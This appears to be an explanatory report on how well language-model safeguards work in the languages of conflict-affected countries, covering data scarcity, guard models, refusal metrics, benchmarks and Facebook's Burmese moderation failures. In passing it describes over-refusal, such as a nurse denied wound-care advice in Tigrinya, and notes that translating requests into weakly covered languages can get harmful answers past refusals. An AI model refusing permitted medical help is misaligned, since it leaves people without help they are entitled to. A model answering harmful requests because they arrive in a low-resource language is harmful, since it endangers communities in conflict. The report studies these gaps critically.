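# Safety coverage of language models in the languages of fragile and conflict-affected states

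## Which languages and which safeguards are in question?

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or inciting an attack on a minority. They also add filters that look for harm in what users type and in what the models write back. Developers and researchers do most of this work in English. The models also answer, with varying skill, in Burmese, Amharic, Somali and scores of other languages, and protections built for English may not work in them. Safety coverage is the degree to which those protections still work in languages other than English.

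Safety failures can do the most harm where people are fighting. A threat that a filter misses in Tigrinya or Burmese may reach people who have weapons and a reason to use them, while the same threat in Danish will usually reach a calm public with a working police force. War also leads ordinary people to ask about wounds, checkpoints, armed groups and ways across a border, and these questions resemble the ones that developers train models to refuse.

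### How the World Bank draws up its lists

"Fragile and conflict-affected states" are usually defined by the World Bank's classification, which the Bank uses to decide how it lends. The Bank has classified such countries since fiscal year 2006 under several names, the first of which was "Low Income Countries Under Stress", according to its *Historical Overview*. Until mid-2026 it kept one list with two tiers. The last edition, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, placed 21 countries and territories under conflict, including Myanmar, Ethiopia, Somalia, Nigeria, Afghanistan, Sudan and Ukraine. It placed another 17 under institutional and social fragility, a varied group that included Eritrea, Chad and Libya as well as Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands.

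In July 2026 the Bank replaced this with two independent lists, so a country can be on one, both or neither. *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (World Bank, 2026) sets out the rules. A country joins the conflict list when at least 20 percent of its population lives in provinces or districts with elevated numbers of conflict deaths. The death counts come from ACLED, a public database of political violence. The first edition of the list covers June 2025 to May 2026 and includes 24 countries. The Institutional Fragility List includes countries that are eligible for the International Development Association, the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, and that score below 3.0 on the Bank's 1-to-6 rating of policies and institutions.

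In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank (2026) conceded that the old list was a poor guide to future trouble because it relied on the previous year's deaths and ratings. Some countries with fairly good ratings had deteriorated sharply, and many with bad ratings were small islands where no war was expected.

The new lists have three limitations as a guide to which languages need protection. The conflict list leaves out organised criminal violence, because the Bank has no expertise in fighting it, so Haiti, where gangs do much of the killing, fits the new definition less well than the old conflict tier. The Bank also keeps its assessment of countries merely at risk of conflict confidential, because it fears that publishing the assessment could help bring conflict about. A developer who relies on the public list will therefore learn that a language needs protection only after many people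 have died. Finally, the strategy foresees updating the lists every six months, but exposure to violence can change faster than that. *New World Disorder* (2026) reports that conflict had reached 65% of Lebanon's population by mid-2026, up from 21% in the last four months of 2025. Recruiting reviewers or labelling a few thousand examples of hate speech usually takes longer than such a change.

Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, in *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, counted more than a billion people in the 39 economies then listed as fragile or conflict-affected. The World Bank expects over 257 million young people to enter the workforce in the affected countries by 2035. Many of them will presumably use a chatbot before they speak to a careers adviser.

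### The languages

The table below lists the countries on the last single list, with the tier each had there. Their status may differ on the lists in force since July 2026. Speaker numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. They include speakers in neighbouring countries and, for languages of trade and administration, second-language speakers.

| Country | Tier, fiscal year 2026 | Main languages | Rough number of speakers |
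|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Conflict | Burmese, Shan, Karen languages, Rohingya | Burmese: tens of millions; the others: low millions |
| Ethiopia | Conflict | Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya, Somali | Amharic and Afaan Oromo: tens of millions each; Tigrinya: about ten million |
| Eritrea | Institutional fragility | Tigrinya, Tigre, Arabic | Tigre: about a million |
| Somalia | Conflict | Somali | Roughly twenty million |
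| Nigeria | Conflict | Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Kanuri | Hausa: tens of millions |
| Niger | Conflict | Hausa, Zarma | Zarma: several million |
| Afghanistan | Conflict | Dari, Pashto | Tens of millions each |
| Sudan | Conflict | Sudanese Arabic, Beja, Fur, Masalit | Sudanese Arabic: tens of millions; the others: a few million at most |
| South Sudan | Conflict | Juba Arabic, Dinka, Nuer | Low millions each |
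| DR Congo | Conflict | Lingala, Congolese Swahili, Tshiluba, Kikongo | Lingala and Congolese Swahili: tens of millions each |
| Mali and Burkina Faso | Conflict | Bambara, Mooré, Fulfulde | Bambara and Mooré: about ten million each |
| Chad | Institutional fragility | Chadian Arabic, Sara languages | Millions |
| Haiti | Conflict | Haitian Creole | More than ten million |

These numbers are not reliable enough for anything finer. The Democratic Republic of Congo last completed a census in 1984, and Afghanistan never finished the one it began in 1979, so estimates for some of these languages differ by many millions of speakers.

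Country lists also match poorly with where languages are spoken. Most Pashto speakers live in Pakistan, and around a million Rohingya live in camps in Bangladesh, but neither country was on either tier. Official languages can be misleading too. French is an official language of Haiti and English of South Sudan, but most people in both countries use other languages in daily life. A safeguard that works in French therefore does little for a Haitian who writes in Creole.

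Script is another complication. Amharic and Tigrinya share the Ge'ez script, so a crude language detector can confuse the two. Hausa speakers mostly write in Latin letters but sometimes in Arabic ones. Rohingya has several competing writing systems, and many of its speakers prefer voice messages to writing.

### War and scarce data are separate problems

A country at war does not necessarily have a language short of data. Ukraine was on the conflict tier, yet Ukrainian has a large press, a large Wikipedia and an active community of language engineers, so developers can find both the text and the people they need to train or test a safeguard in it. Standard Arabic, the written language of Syria, Yemen and Iraq, has even more data, while Tigrinya has a small fraction of what either language has. Among countries on the institutional tier, Venezuela uses Spanish, one of the best-supplied languages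 in the world. Tuvaluan text is extremely scarce online, although Tuvalu is at peace.

A low-resource language has little digital text and little labelled data for its number of speakers. This scarcity makes safeguards more likely to fail, and conflict makes the consequences worse. The languages that matter most here are therefore low-resource languages spoken in places affected by conflict, including Tigrinya, Somali, Hausa, Burmese and Pashto.

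These languages differ in how much related text models can learn from. Dari is the Afghan form of Persian, so models can draw on the abundant text from Iran, whereas Pashto has no close relative with as much text. For Congolese Swahili, models can similarly draw on text from Kenya and Tanzania. Sudanese Arabic looks well covered because standard Arabic is, but people chat and threaten each other in dialect, so a filter trained on newspapers may miss the dialect's insults entirely.

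### What stands between a user and a harmful answer

The protections come in layers, and each needs something different from a language.

Safety training happens before release. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text, which teaches it to continue any kind of text, including harmful text. The developer then trains it on examples of harmful requests answered with refusals, and usually on pairs of answers ranked by people or other models, so that it becomes more likely to refuse than to comply. To do this directly in Hausa, a developer needs harmful requests phrased as Hausa speakers would phrase them, good refusals in Hausa, and raters who can tell a sound answer from a merely fluent one. Few developers collect much of this for small languages. Developers rely instead on transfer, hoping that a model trained to refuse a request in English will recognise the same request in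 Hausa, which requires at least that the model understand the request.

A guard model is a separate, often smaller model that checks prompts or answers against a written safety policy. The operator can place it before the main model to block requests, after it to block replies, or in both positions. It typically returns a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block. It needs labelled examples of harm in the language and, just as much, examples of harmless text that resembles harm, such as news reports of a massacre or a mother's question about a child's burns. Without these harmless examples, a threshold strict enough to catch threats will also block journalism. Some operators translate everything into English and run the guard on the translation, so its accuracy depends on how well the translation system handles slang, code words and ethnic slurs.

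Account monitoring works across conversations, so it can pick up possible warning signs that a single question would not show, such as forty questions about fertiliser in a week from an account that also asks about crowds. Some of its signals do not depend on language, namely payment details, volume, timing and links to accounts already banned. The rest come from automatic classifiers and summaries of what the user wrote, which need to work in the user's language.

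Human review is the last layer. Staff or contractors read flagged conversations and decide whether to warn, ban or report the user. They have to know the language, its dialects and its current political vocabulary. In a civil war, the employer must also consider which side its reviewers come from and whether the work puts their families at risk. A company can hire a thousand English readers in a month, but it will have more trouble finding ten trustworthy readers of Tigrinya, and more still finding one of Masalit.

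Layered safeguards help most when they fail independently. Suppose that safety training misses 30% of harmful requests in some language, and a guard model misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of harmful requests get past both (0.3 × 0.2). But if both systems miss requests that use the same idioms, because both learned mostly from English, the share can rise as high as 20%, at which point the safety training stops nothing that the guard model misses. Human review has a related weakness, because reviewers mostly see what an automatic system has flagged. If the classifiers cannot read a language, they may flag very little in it, and reviewers will then see few signs of harmful use.

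Not every user is protected by all of these layers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run the model on their own machines. The effects of safety training are part of the weights, though further training can remove them. Whoever operates the service must provide the guard, the monitoring and the reviewers, and a small company or aid organisation may have none of these.

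### Four ways to fail

Harmful help is the failure most people have in mind, where the model understands a dangerous request and gives a usable answer. An attacker who speaks only English can also get such an answer by using a translation program, so weak safety coverage in Somali is also a problem for people outside Somali-speaking communities.

Unclear output is a reply that is off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. It is neither a refusal nor a helpful answer. Any protection it gives is accidental and disappears as the model gets better at the language.

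Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. For example, a nurse who asks in Tigrinya how to dress a gunshot wound, and is told that the model cannot discuss violence, doesn't get useful medical advice. A developer that responds to poor coverage by making its filters stricter in small languages will cause more over-refusals.

Some advice is dangerous only in the local setting. Advising people to report threats to the police is sensible in most of Europe, but it could be disastrous for a member of a minority that the police are rounding up. Advice to carry identity papers could be just as dangerous where the papers show ethnicity and militias run the roadblocks. A filter or a foreign reader would find nothing harmful in such an answer, even with a perfect translation, and only someone who knows the place is likely to recognize the danger.

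### The basic measures

Three measures are common in research on the subject. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The refusal gap is the refusal rate in English minus the refusal rate in another language, for the same requests. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

An invented example shows how they differ. A researcher gives a model 200 harmful requests in English, then the same 200 in language X. The researcher then repeats the test in X on the model's successor, whose results in English are unchanged.

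| Test | Refusals | Harmful answers | Unclear outputs | Refusal rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 180 | 14 | 6 | 90% | 7% |
| X, first model | 120 | 30 | 50 | 60% | 15% |
| X, successor | 130 | 60 | 10 | 65% | 30% |

With the first model, the refusal gap is 30 percentage points, but the unsafe rate is only 8 points higher in X than in English because a quarter of the replies in X are incoherent. The successor refuses slightly more often and the gap shrinks to 25 points, but the unsafe rate doubles because the successor writes X well enough to help someone with bad intentions. A study would miss this increase if it reported only refusals or counted everything short of a refusal as harm.

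None of the three numbers measures over-refusal. A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so detecting over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests. With 200 requests, a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

Researchers can put "the same requests" to a model in another language by translating them literally or by localising them. A literal translation keeps the content the same but can read unlike anything a native speaker would write. A localised prompt, which native speakers rewrite in the idiom and setting of their own community, is closer to real use but is no longer quite the same request as the English one. To label the replies, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that marks other models' answers as safe or unsafe,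 but it may be no better at Tigrinya than the model being tested.

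## How little data exists in Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya and similar languages?

Developers need three kinds of data in a language: raw text for a model's first training, labelled examples of harm for safety training and filters, and test sets of requests or posts for measuring how well the protections work. All three are scarce in Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali, Hausa and Pashto, though raw text is less so than the other two.

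### Raw text

Most raw text comes from crawls, in which a program downloads billions of web pages. Research groups take these pages, many of them from the non-profit archive Common Crawl, sort them by language and publish the cleaned result. AI companies rarely disclose their training data, and some have also licensed books or private data, but they draw on the same web, so the public collections are a fair guide to what exists.

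*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents probably the largest of these collections, with about 30 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). English makes up 55% of it, and nearly 200 other languages share the rest. The table below uses the previous release, HPLT 2.0. Most of the counts come from *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), and the Somali ones come from *SomaliWeb v1* (Dahir, 2026). Speaker numbers are rough.

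| Language | Pages | Words | Speakers | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.4 billion | about 3 trillion | 1.5 billion | 2,900 |
| Dutch | 139 million | 71 billion | 24 million | 5,800 |
| Somali | 967,000 | 505 million | 25 million | 39 |
| Burmese | 1.4 million | 453 million | 40 million | 34 |
| Pashto | 467,000 | 279 million | 50 million | 9 |
| Mooré | 931 | 808,000 | 10 million | 0.1 |
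| Nuer | 272 | 393,000 | 2 million | 0.1 |

The whole Nuer collection is about as long as four novels. Somali and Dutch have about the same number of speakers, but Dutch has more than 140 times as many pages. Basque has under a million speakers but two million pages in the same release, which is more than Burmese has. A small population therefore does not explain the shortage.

Burmese writers do not put spaces between words, so the Burmese word count is a count of longer chunks of text. The Pashto label names only the southern variety, and the last column rests on the assumption that this label covers most written Pashto. The English word count is an estimate from 3.9 trillion tokens at 1.3 tokens per word, the rate EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* uses for English web text.

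Somali has the most web text of any language in the Horn of Africa, according to Dahir. Amharic, with 57 million speakers, must therefore have fewer than 17 pages per 1,000 speakers in this release. Tigrinya, with nine million speakers, has an even smaller total. Hausa is probably in the same range as Amharic. Persian, which also serves for Dari, has over 300 times as many words in HPLT 2.0 as Pashto.

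The raw counts also flatter these languages, because much of the text is repeated or damaged. Dahir went through the Somali part of HPLT 2.0, which its makers had already cleaned, and found that 17.3% of the documents were exact copies of others. Of the documents that remained after short ones were gone, 56.1% contained garbled characters, the kind that appear when software reads text in the wrong encoding. That figure sounds worse than it is, since a single broken apostrophe was enough to count. (Burmese has a harder encoding problem of its own, which caused trouble for Facebook.)

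After merging the Somali pages with two smaller sources and cleaning the result, Dahir had about 303 million of 588 million words left. Some of the loss was deliberate, because the last filter scored each document by its similarity to Somali Wikipedia and removed the lowest-scoring 15%, regardless of quality. Such a filter favours encyclopedic prose and probably discards a good deal of chat and slang, where threats and insults are most common. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline that adapts its filters to each language's statistics. This reduces the risk of applying English rules to languages they do not fit, but it cannot increase the amount of text that exists in a language.

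The subject matter is narrow too. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which more than half of the documents came from Bible websites. A model can learn grammar from scripture, but it will learn very little about how people in Juba or Maiduguri argue online.

### Pages in the wrong language

To build a corpus in one language, a developer runs every page in a crawl through a language identifier, a program that guesses the language from letters and words. For rare languages, even a very accurate identifier produces a bad corpus. Amharic accounted for 0.0046% of pages in a 2026 crawl, or 46 in a million, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-generated report that takes the share from the crawl archive's official statistics. Suppose an identifier recognises all the Amharic pages and mislabels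 0.01% of the other pages as Amharic. From a million pages, it would collect 46 real Amharic pages and about 100 false ones, so about two thirds of the corpus would be in other languages.

The Ge'ez script protects Amharic from most language-identification mistakes, apart from confusion with Tigrinya. Hausa and Somali lack this protection because they use Latin letters. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Uzbek page of birthday greetings that GlotLID, one of the best identifiers, labelled as Hausa.

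Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight language identifiers on web text in 109 language varieties, labeled by people who knew the languages. They scored each identifier from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines the share of a language's pages that it finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Over the languages it supports, GlotLID averaged 96.5 on clean sentences translated from Wikipedia and 68.6 on the web text. The two sets cover different languages, so the messiness of web text does not explain all of the drop. On the other hand, the researchers could only sample pages that an existing tool had already assigned to a language, which leaves out the text that every tool misses.

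The study's test set has 16,455 lines of Hausa and 1,617 of Amharic but none of Burmese, Tigrinya, Somali or Pashto. Dahir's small test includes Somali, with 40 passages in each of five languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older program langdetect scored 0.88 on Somali, GlotLID 0.83 and a version of fastText 0.14. With so few passages, the first two are effectively tied, but that version of fastText clearly fails. It is also by far the fastest, at about 179,000 documents per second against 417 for langdetect, which makes it tempting for anyone sorting billions of pages.

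Machine-translated pages are harder to remove because they are in the right language. Site owners can translate a shop or gambling page into dozens of languages at almost no cost. In languages with few pages written by people, these translations can make up a larger share of the total, and a model trained on them learns the translation program's mistakes as normal usage.

How common machine-translated text is in most conflict-zone languages is unknown. Oepen and colleagues had fluent speakers inspect samples in 23 languages and mark "unnatural" text, which included obvious machine translation and lists of search keywords. Yoruba was the only language from sub-Saharan Africa. Between 0 and 5% of its documents were unnatural, and between 4 and 11% were in the wrong language. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but judgements of what is unnatural are very subjective. One of two Czech reviewers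 marked 34% of documents as unnatural and the other marked 1%. Bosnian had the highest share of text in the wrong language, because most of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

### How a tokenizer splits a sentence

Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The most common method of building this vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes (the units in which computers store text). A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of writing, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words soon become single pieces, but words in a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments because few of their pieces are joined.

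Researchers measure the effect in tokens per word. They divide the number of tokens in each sentence by its number of words and average the results:

tokens per word = (1 / number of sentences) × Σ (tokens in sentence / words in sentence)

Take the sentence "The water is clean". Any major tokenizer has all four words in its vocabulary, which gives four tokens, or 1.0 per word. In Amharic the sentence is ውሃው ንጹህ ነው, three words and eight characters. Each Ge'ez character takes up three bytes, where an English letter takes one, so with the two spaces the sentence comes to 26 bytes. The number of tokens depends on how much Amharic the tokenizer has seen:

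- With all three words in the vocabulary, there are 3 tokens, or 1.0 per word.
- With only single Amharic characters in the vocabulary, there are 8 tokens plus 2 for the spaces, or 3.3 per word.
- With no Amharic at all, the tokenizer falls back on bytes and produces 26 tokens, or 8.7 per word.

Real tokenizers fall between these extremes, and newer ones with larger vocabularies tend to do better. Counting tokens per word slightly overstates Amharic's disadvantage, because Amharic attaches "the" to the noun and so uses three words in the example where English uses four. Comparing whole sentences avoids this problem and gives a ratio of 2.5, from 10 tokens in Amharic and 4 in English. The whole sentence is the only sensible unit for Burmese, which is written without marking where words end. Burmese characters also take three bytes each, and a single syllable often needs several characters.

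Languages in Latin script need fewer extra tokens. Dahir trained a tokenizer with a 16,000-entry vocabulary on Somali text and ran it on 1,012 Somali sentences. It needed 40.2% fewer tokens than the tokenizer OpenAI built for GPT-4, which therefore used about 1.7 times as many. Dahir did not test whether a model trained with the Somali tokenizer would understand Somali any better. Developers generally charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can take in at once, so a Somali speaker pays more for the same question and can fit less of a long document into the model's input.

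### Labelled examples of harm

The largest hate-speech collection for these languages is AfriHate (Muhammad et al., 2025), which contains about 75,000 social media posts in 15 African languages, including Amharic, Tigrinya, Afaan Oromo, Somali, Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that the AfriHate team searched for posts with keywords specific to each culture and that native speakers labelled them. It adds that more than 20 institutions took part, with money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in neglected languages.

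That is about 5,000 posts per language, and most of those are not hate speech. Some of the languages have fewer than 200 examples of hate speech, too few to cover both ethnic slurs and coded threats. Smaller collections also exist for single languages, such as sets of Tigrinya YouTube comments and Pashto tweets, but they contain tens of thousands of items at most.

Large multilingual safety datasets do exist. PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, has 1.91 million training examples, but Mustafa and Wu report that 77% of them are machine translations of English data. Translation is cheap, but it can go wrong in ways specific to harmful text. During work on another benchmark, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and softened some of the rest. LinguaSafe found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and reduced this to 12% by combining language models with human editors. Bengali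 has hundreds of millions of speakers and fairly good translation software. A team working in Tigrinya would start from a worse position and have fewer editors.

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms somebody thought of in English. It will not include the name one clan uses to insult another, or a proverb that has become a call to violence.

Hate-speech labels help to train filters, but safety training also needs ranked pairs of answers, known as preference data, and almost none exists in these languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, name the lack of native-language preference data as one cause of weak protection. Their examples come from languages such as Hindi and Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. In the Hindi project, 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered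 ones, which suggests that a small language might manage with a modest amount of good data. However, the Hindi team had a very large model that translated well into Hindi and automatic quality measures to filter by, which may not be available for Somali or Tigrinya.

Careful labelling can partly make up for a small dataset. Mustafa and Wu cite a hate-speech detection contest covering English and three Indian languages. The best score was in Bodo, which had the least data of the four. The Bodo labellers agreed with each other far more than the English ones did, and the Bodo posts were easier to classify.

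### How war cuts the supply

War reduces both the amount of text in a language and the number of people available to label it. Most of the world's Tigrinya speakers live in Tigray or Eritrea. When fighting began in Tigray in November 2020, the region lost its phone and internet connections, and most of it stayed offline for about two years. In Eritrea, the government had closed the private press in 2001, so Tigrinya speakers there had no independent newspaper to write for.

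News matters most here because it supplies so much of the text on the web. Oepen and colleagues sorted documents in 104 languages by type and found that news reports were generally the most common. After the coup of February 2021, Myanmar's military blocked Facebook, restricted mobile data and revoked the licences of five independent news outlets. In Afghanistan, about two fifths of news outlets closed within months of the Taliban's return to power in August 2021. Foreign broadcasters fill some of the gap. One of the few Somali text collections that existed before Dahir's consists of 4,910 articles from BBC Somali.

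Fleeing a war can reduce or increase how much people write online. Some 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in 2017, where the authorities restricted mobile internet in the camps for about a year from September 2019. Refugees who reach Europe or North America may write more than they could at home, and several Burmese newsrooms now publish from exile. Nobody seems to have measured the net loss of text from any of these wars. They don't explain the whole shortage, since Tigrinya was scarce online long before the Tigray war began in 2020.

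Labellers can face the same dangers in a civil war as human reviewers. Moderators in Nairobi who reviewed Ethiopian posts for a Facebook contractor have said in court papers that an Ethiopian rebel group threatened them for removing its content. Hate speech labellers have to read similar material, and many have good reason to turn down the work.

### Test sets

In a 2026 review of safety testing outside English, published in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety, Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Native speakers supplied all or nearly all of the material in only eight. Two were entirely translated from English, two were entirely machine-written and the other 25 were mixtures. Low-resource languages were the main subject of nine of the ten ability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. This suggests that there are researchers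 who can write good tests in these languages, but that safety work has mostly not involved them.

Of the eight native-made benchmarks, only AfriHate is devoted to African languages, and it consists of posts for a filter to classify. None of the eight therefore contains requests written by a native speaker of Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali or Hausa to test whether a chatbot would refuse them. Nine of the 37 works cover a single language, either English, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Polish or Portuguese. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 cover only the standard written form of a language, which is a serious gap for a language like Sudanese Arabic.

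These ratings are less reliable than they look. Mustafa scored every benchmark, and Wu rescored 12 of them without seeing Mustafa's scores. They gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, and whether the data was native was one of the questions they agreed on least. They tightened their definitions afterwards, but the count of eight could easily shift by a few.

Lemofouet and colleagues started from about 1,500 papers, kept 50, and name three African safety benchmarks. The first, LSR, covers refusal in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, the second tests compliance with locally grounded policies, and the third tests truthfulness. None of the three is among Mustafa and Wu's 37, and AfriHate is missing from Lemofouet and colleagues' list. Because these two reviews of the same subject in the same year overlap so little on Africa, each has probably missed other work too. Both rely largely on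 English-language publications. Lemofouet and colleagues also searched by name for Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic but not for Burmese, Somali, Tigrinya or Pashto, and they used a language model for the first round of screening.

Even with that caution, the gaps are wide. Neither review names a safety benchmark designed for Burmese, Pashto or Dari, although Burmese may be one of several languages in Southeast Asian collections. The reviews cover Tigrinya and Somali only through AfriHate, and they name nothing for Fur, Masalit, Dinka or Nuer.

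Both reviews also omitted a Somali test set. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) uses 100 harmful requests in English and Somali, in seven categories from hate speech to weapons. The requests come from two English benchmarks, and Dahir, a Somali speaker, was the only person who verified the translations. The requests test whether a model that refuses in English also refuses in Somali, but they include no threats that originated in Somali. Each category has only 10 to 20 requests, too few to show whether a model handles hate speech worse than, say, fraud. Dahir, an independent researcher, also created the main public Somali corpus with full documentation and its tokenizer, and built the corpus on a single laptop.

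## What went wrong when Facebook moderated Burmese?

Facebook's moderation of Burmese is probably the best-documented failure of harm detection in a low-resource language, and it happened years before today's chatbots. From about 2012, Buddhist nationalists and the army used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the west of Myanmar. In August 2017 the security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that set off the mass flight to Bangladesh. Facebook's rules already banned hate speech, but the company had very few people who could read Burmese, and its software processed the language poorly.

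### A country comes online

In 2012 only 1.1% of Myanmar's population used the internet. A year later the government let foreign phone companies in, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. The phone companies then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Most phones came with the app installed, and some shopkeepers set up the customer's account. By January 2018 Myanmar had about 20 million Facebook users, as many as it had internet users. Facebook had not planned this boom, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018).

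Facebook was warned repeatedly between 2013 and 2015. Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, went to its California headquarters in November 2013 to tell a vice president about anti-Muslim hate speech on the site. During 2014, Matt Schissler, later a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, gave staff specific examples, including fake accounts and a page in Burmese that called for genocide. In July 2014, a false rumour of rape, spread partly on Facebook, set off riots in Mandalay in which two men died, and the government briefly blocked the site. David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, spoke at headquarters in May 2015 to about a dozen employees in person and others by video.

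After the riots in Mandalay, Facebook agreed that officials could email it about false news. Chris Tun, a consultant who arranged the meetings for the government, told Reuters that the officials had to translate the Burmese posts into English before the company could deal with them.

### Who could read the posts

In 2014 Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started in early 2015, and later that year there were about four, in Dublin and Manila. Myanmar then had 7.3 million active users. Former reviewers of Southeast Asian content said they often had to judge 1,000 or more items a day, sometimes in a few seconds each. Facebook said it did not require reviewers to meet a quota. At 1,000 items each, four reviewers could check about one item a day for every 1,800 users.

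Facebook outsourced most of the work to the consulting company Accenture, which ran an operation called "Project Honey Badger". The operation was based first in Manila and from 2016 in Kuala Lumpur, where Burmese speakers were easier to recruit. Staff signed one-year contracts and agreed not to name the client. Before the project hired its first two Burmese speakers in 2015, English-speaking moderators handled the posts from Myanmar. One of these moderators told Reuters that when they could not read possible hate speech, they said so and left it to Facebook.

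Hiring picked up only after the killings. In June 2018, about 60 people at Honey Badger reviewed posts from 18 million users, or 300,000 users per reviewer. In November, Warofka (2018), a product policy manager at Facebook, put the number of reviewers at 99 in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, or about 200,000 users per reviewer. These ratios understate the load because only some reviewers are working at any given time.

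The reviewers also lacked context. People in Myanmar asked Facebook to let reviewers see a whole comment thread instead of one comment at a time, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) that the non-profit consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) wrote for the company. BSR also found that most users in Myanmar shared a post by copying its text into a new one, so deleting the original did not remove the copies.

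### Waiting for users to complain

Facebook had so few people reading Burmese posts that it depended on users to report bad ones. Honey Badger's reviewers worked through a queue of mostly reported items and did not search for hate speech themselves. For years, the reporting system was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak, and reporting a post took several steps.

Even skilled users struggled to report posts. In 2014, activists complained about a photograph of an aid worker posted with a caption calling him a traitor. Facebook replied that the photograph did not break its rules. Six weeks and several complaints later, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph but not the caption. The United Nations complained five times without success about a post that attacked a human rights worker and drew comments calling for his murder, according to The Intercept's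 *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times* (2018).

Su (2018), a Facebook product manager, conceded in *Update on Myanmar* that users reported little Burmese content, and blamed the reporting tools, font problems and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. Users probably also reported little such content because many of those who saw anti-Rohingya posts agreed with them.

Local volunteers filled part of the gap in Facebook's moderation. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, said in an interview that the company's systems had detected inflammatory messages in Myanmar the previous September. Six Myanmar organisations wrote back, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

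### Two encodings for one script

Automatic detection should have reduced the dependence on reports, but two incompatible systems for encoding Burmese script were in use, an obstacle that English does not have.

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard, fixes which number stands for which character. Zawgyi, the font that most people in Myanmar used, took the same range of numbers but gave some of them other meanings and stored characters in a different order. The Burmese word နေ ("to stay") has two parts, a consonant pronounced n and a vowel that appears to its left. Unicode stores the consonant first, as 1014 1031, while Zawgyi stores the vowel first, as 1031 1014. The two look identical on phones with the matching font, but a program that compares numbers treats them as different words. In Unicode, 103A is a mark that silences a consonant's built-in vowel, but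 Zawgyi uses the same number for a mark that adds a y sound.

The same word could be typed in more than one way in Zawgyi. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an engineering post from 2019, explains that typists could enter some vowels before or after the consonant and get the same result on the screen. A filter with a list of slurs would have needed every variant of each slur, and a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, would have had to learn the variants separately.

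Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi in 2018, according to Su. Their owners could not properly read Facebook's help pages, including the instructions for reporting a post, because the pages were in Unicode. Zawgyi also displayed only Burmese, so it was no use to people who wrote in Shan or Mon.

Zawgyi and Unicode share the same numbers, so a stored post doesn't show which system its author used. Facebook used a method and software from Google to train a model on posts whose encoding it knew. The model estimates whether a sequence of numbers is more likely in Zawgyi or in Unicode, and a converter then turns Zawgyi into Unicode before the text reaches the hate-speech classifiers. The model is less reliable on short texts, which is a weakness on a site full of short comments. Facebook added this conversion about a year after the massacres and about a year before the 2019 post. Until then,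 it had used a less accurate converter built on hand-written rules.

Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019) reports that Myanmar's ministries had moved to Unicode by April 2019 and that the rest of the country was preparing to follow that autumn. Saw Aung Myin (2025) wrote in an update on a petition site that Facebook had switched off automatic conversion for its users in mid-2025. If so, people with old phones will again see garbled text, though Facebook may still convert posts before its classifiers process them.

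A classifier also needs labelled examples, which fixing the encoding could not supply. Reviewers' decisions on posts can serve as those examples, but a company with four reviewers in a language collects very few. Several people whom BSR interviewed doubted that software could learn Burmese from so little data. Facebook's translation feature gave some reason for that doubt. Reuters found a post calling for the killing of every Muslim in Myanmar, which Facebook translated into English as a harmless remark about a rainbow. The company said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

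Facebook also removed innocent posts because it relied on simple word lists. In 2017 it began taking down posts that contained a common slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent, but the same syllables occur in the Burmese word for chickpeas.

### What the detection rate measured

Facebook's main evidence of improvement was its proactive detection rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before users reported it. For hate speech in Myanmar, the rate rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. Su credited better technology and more staff. The extra staff probably account for a good part of the rise to 52%, because that rise came before the better font converter.

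The rate has a simple formula:

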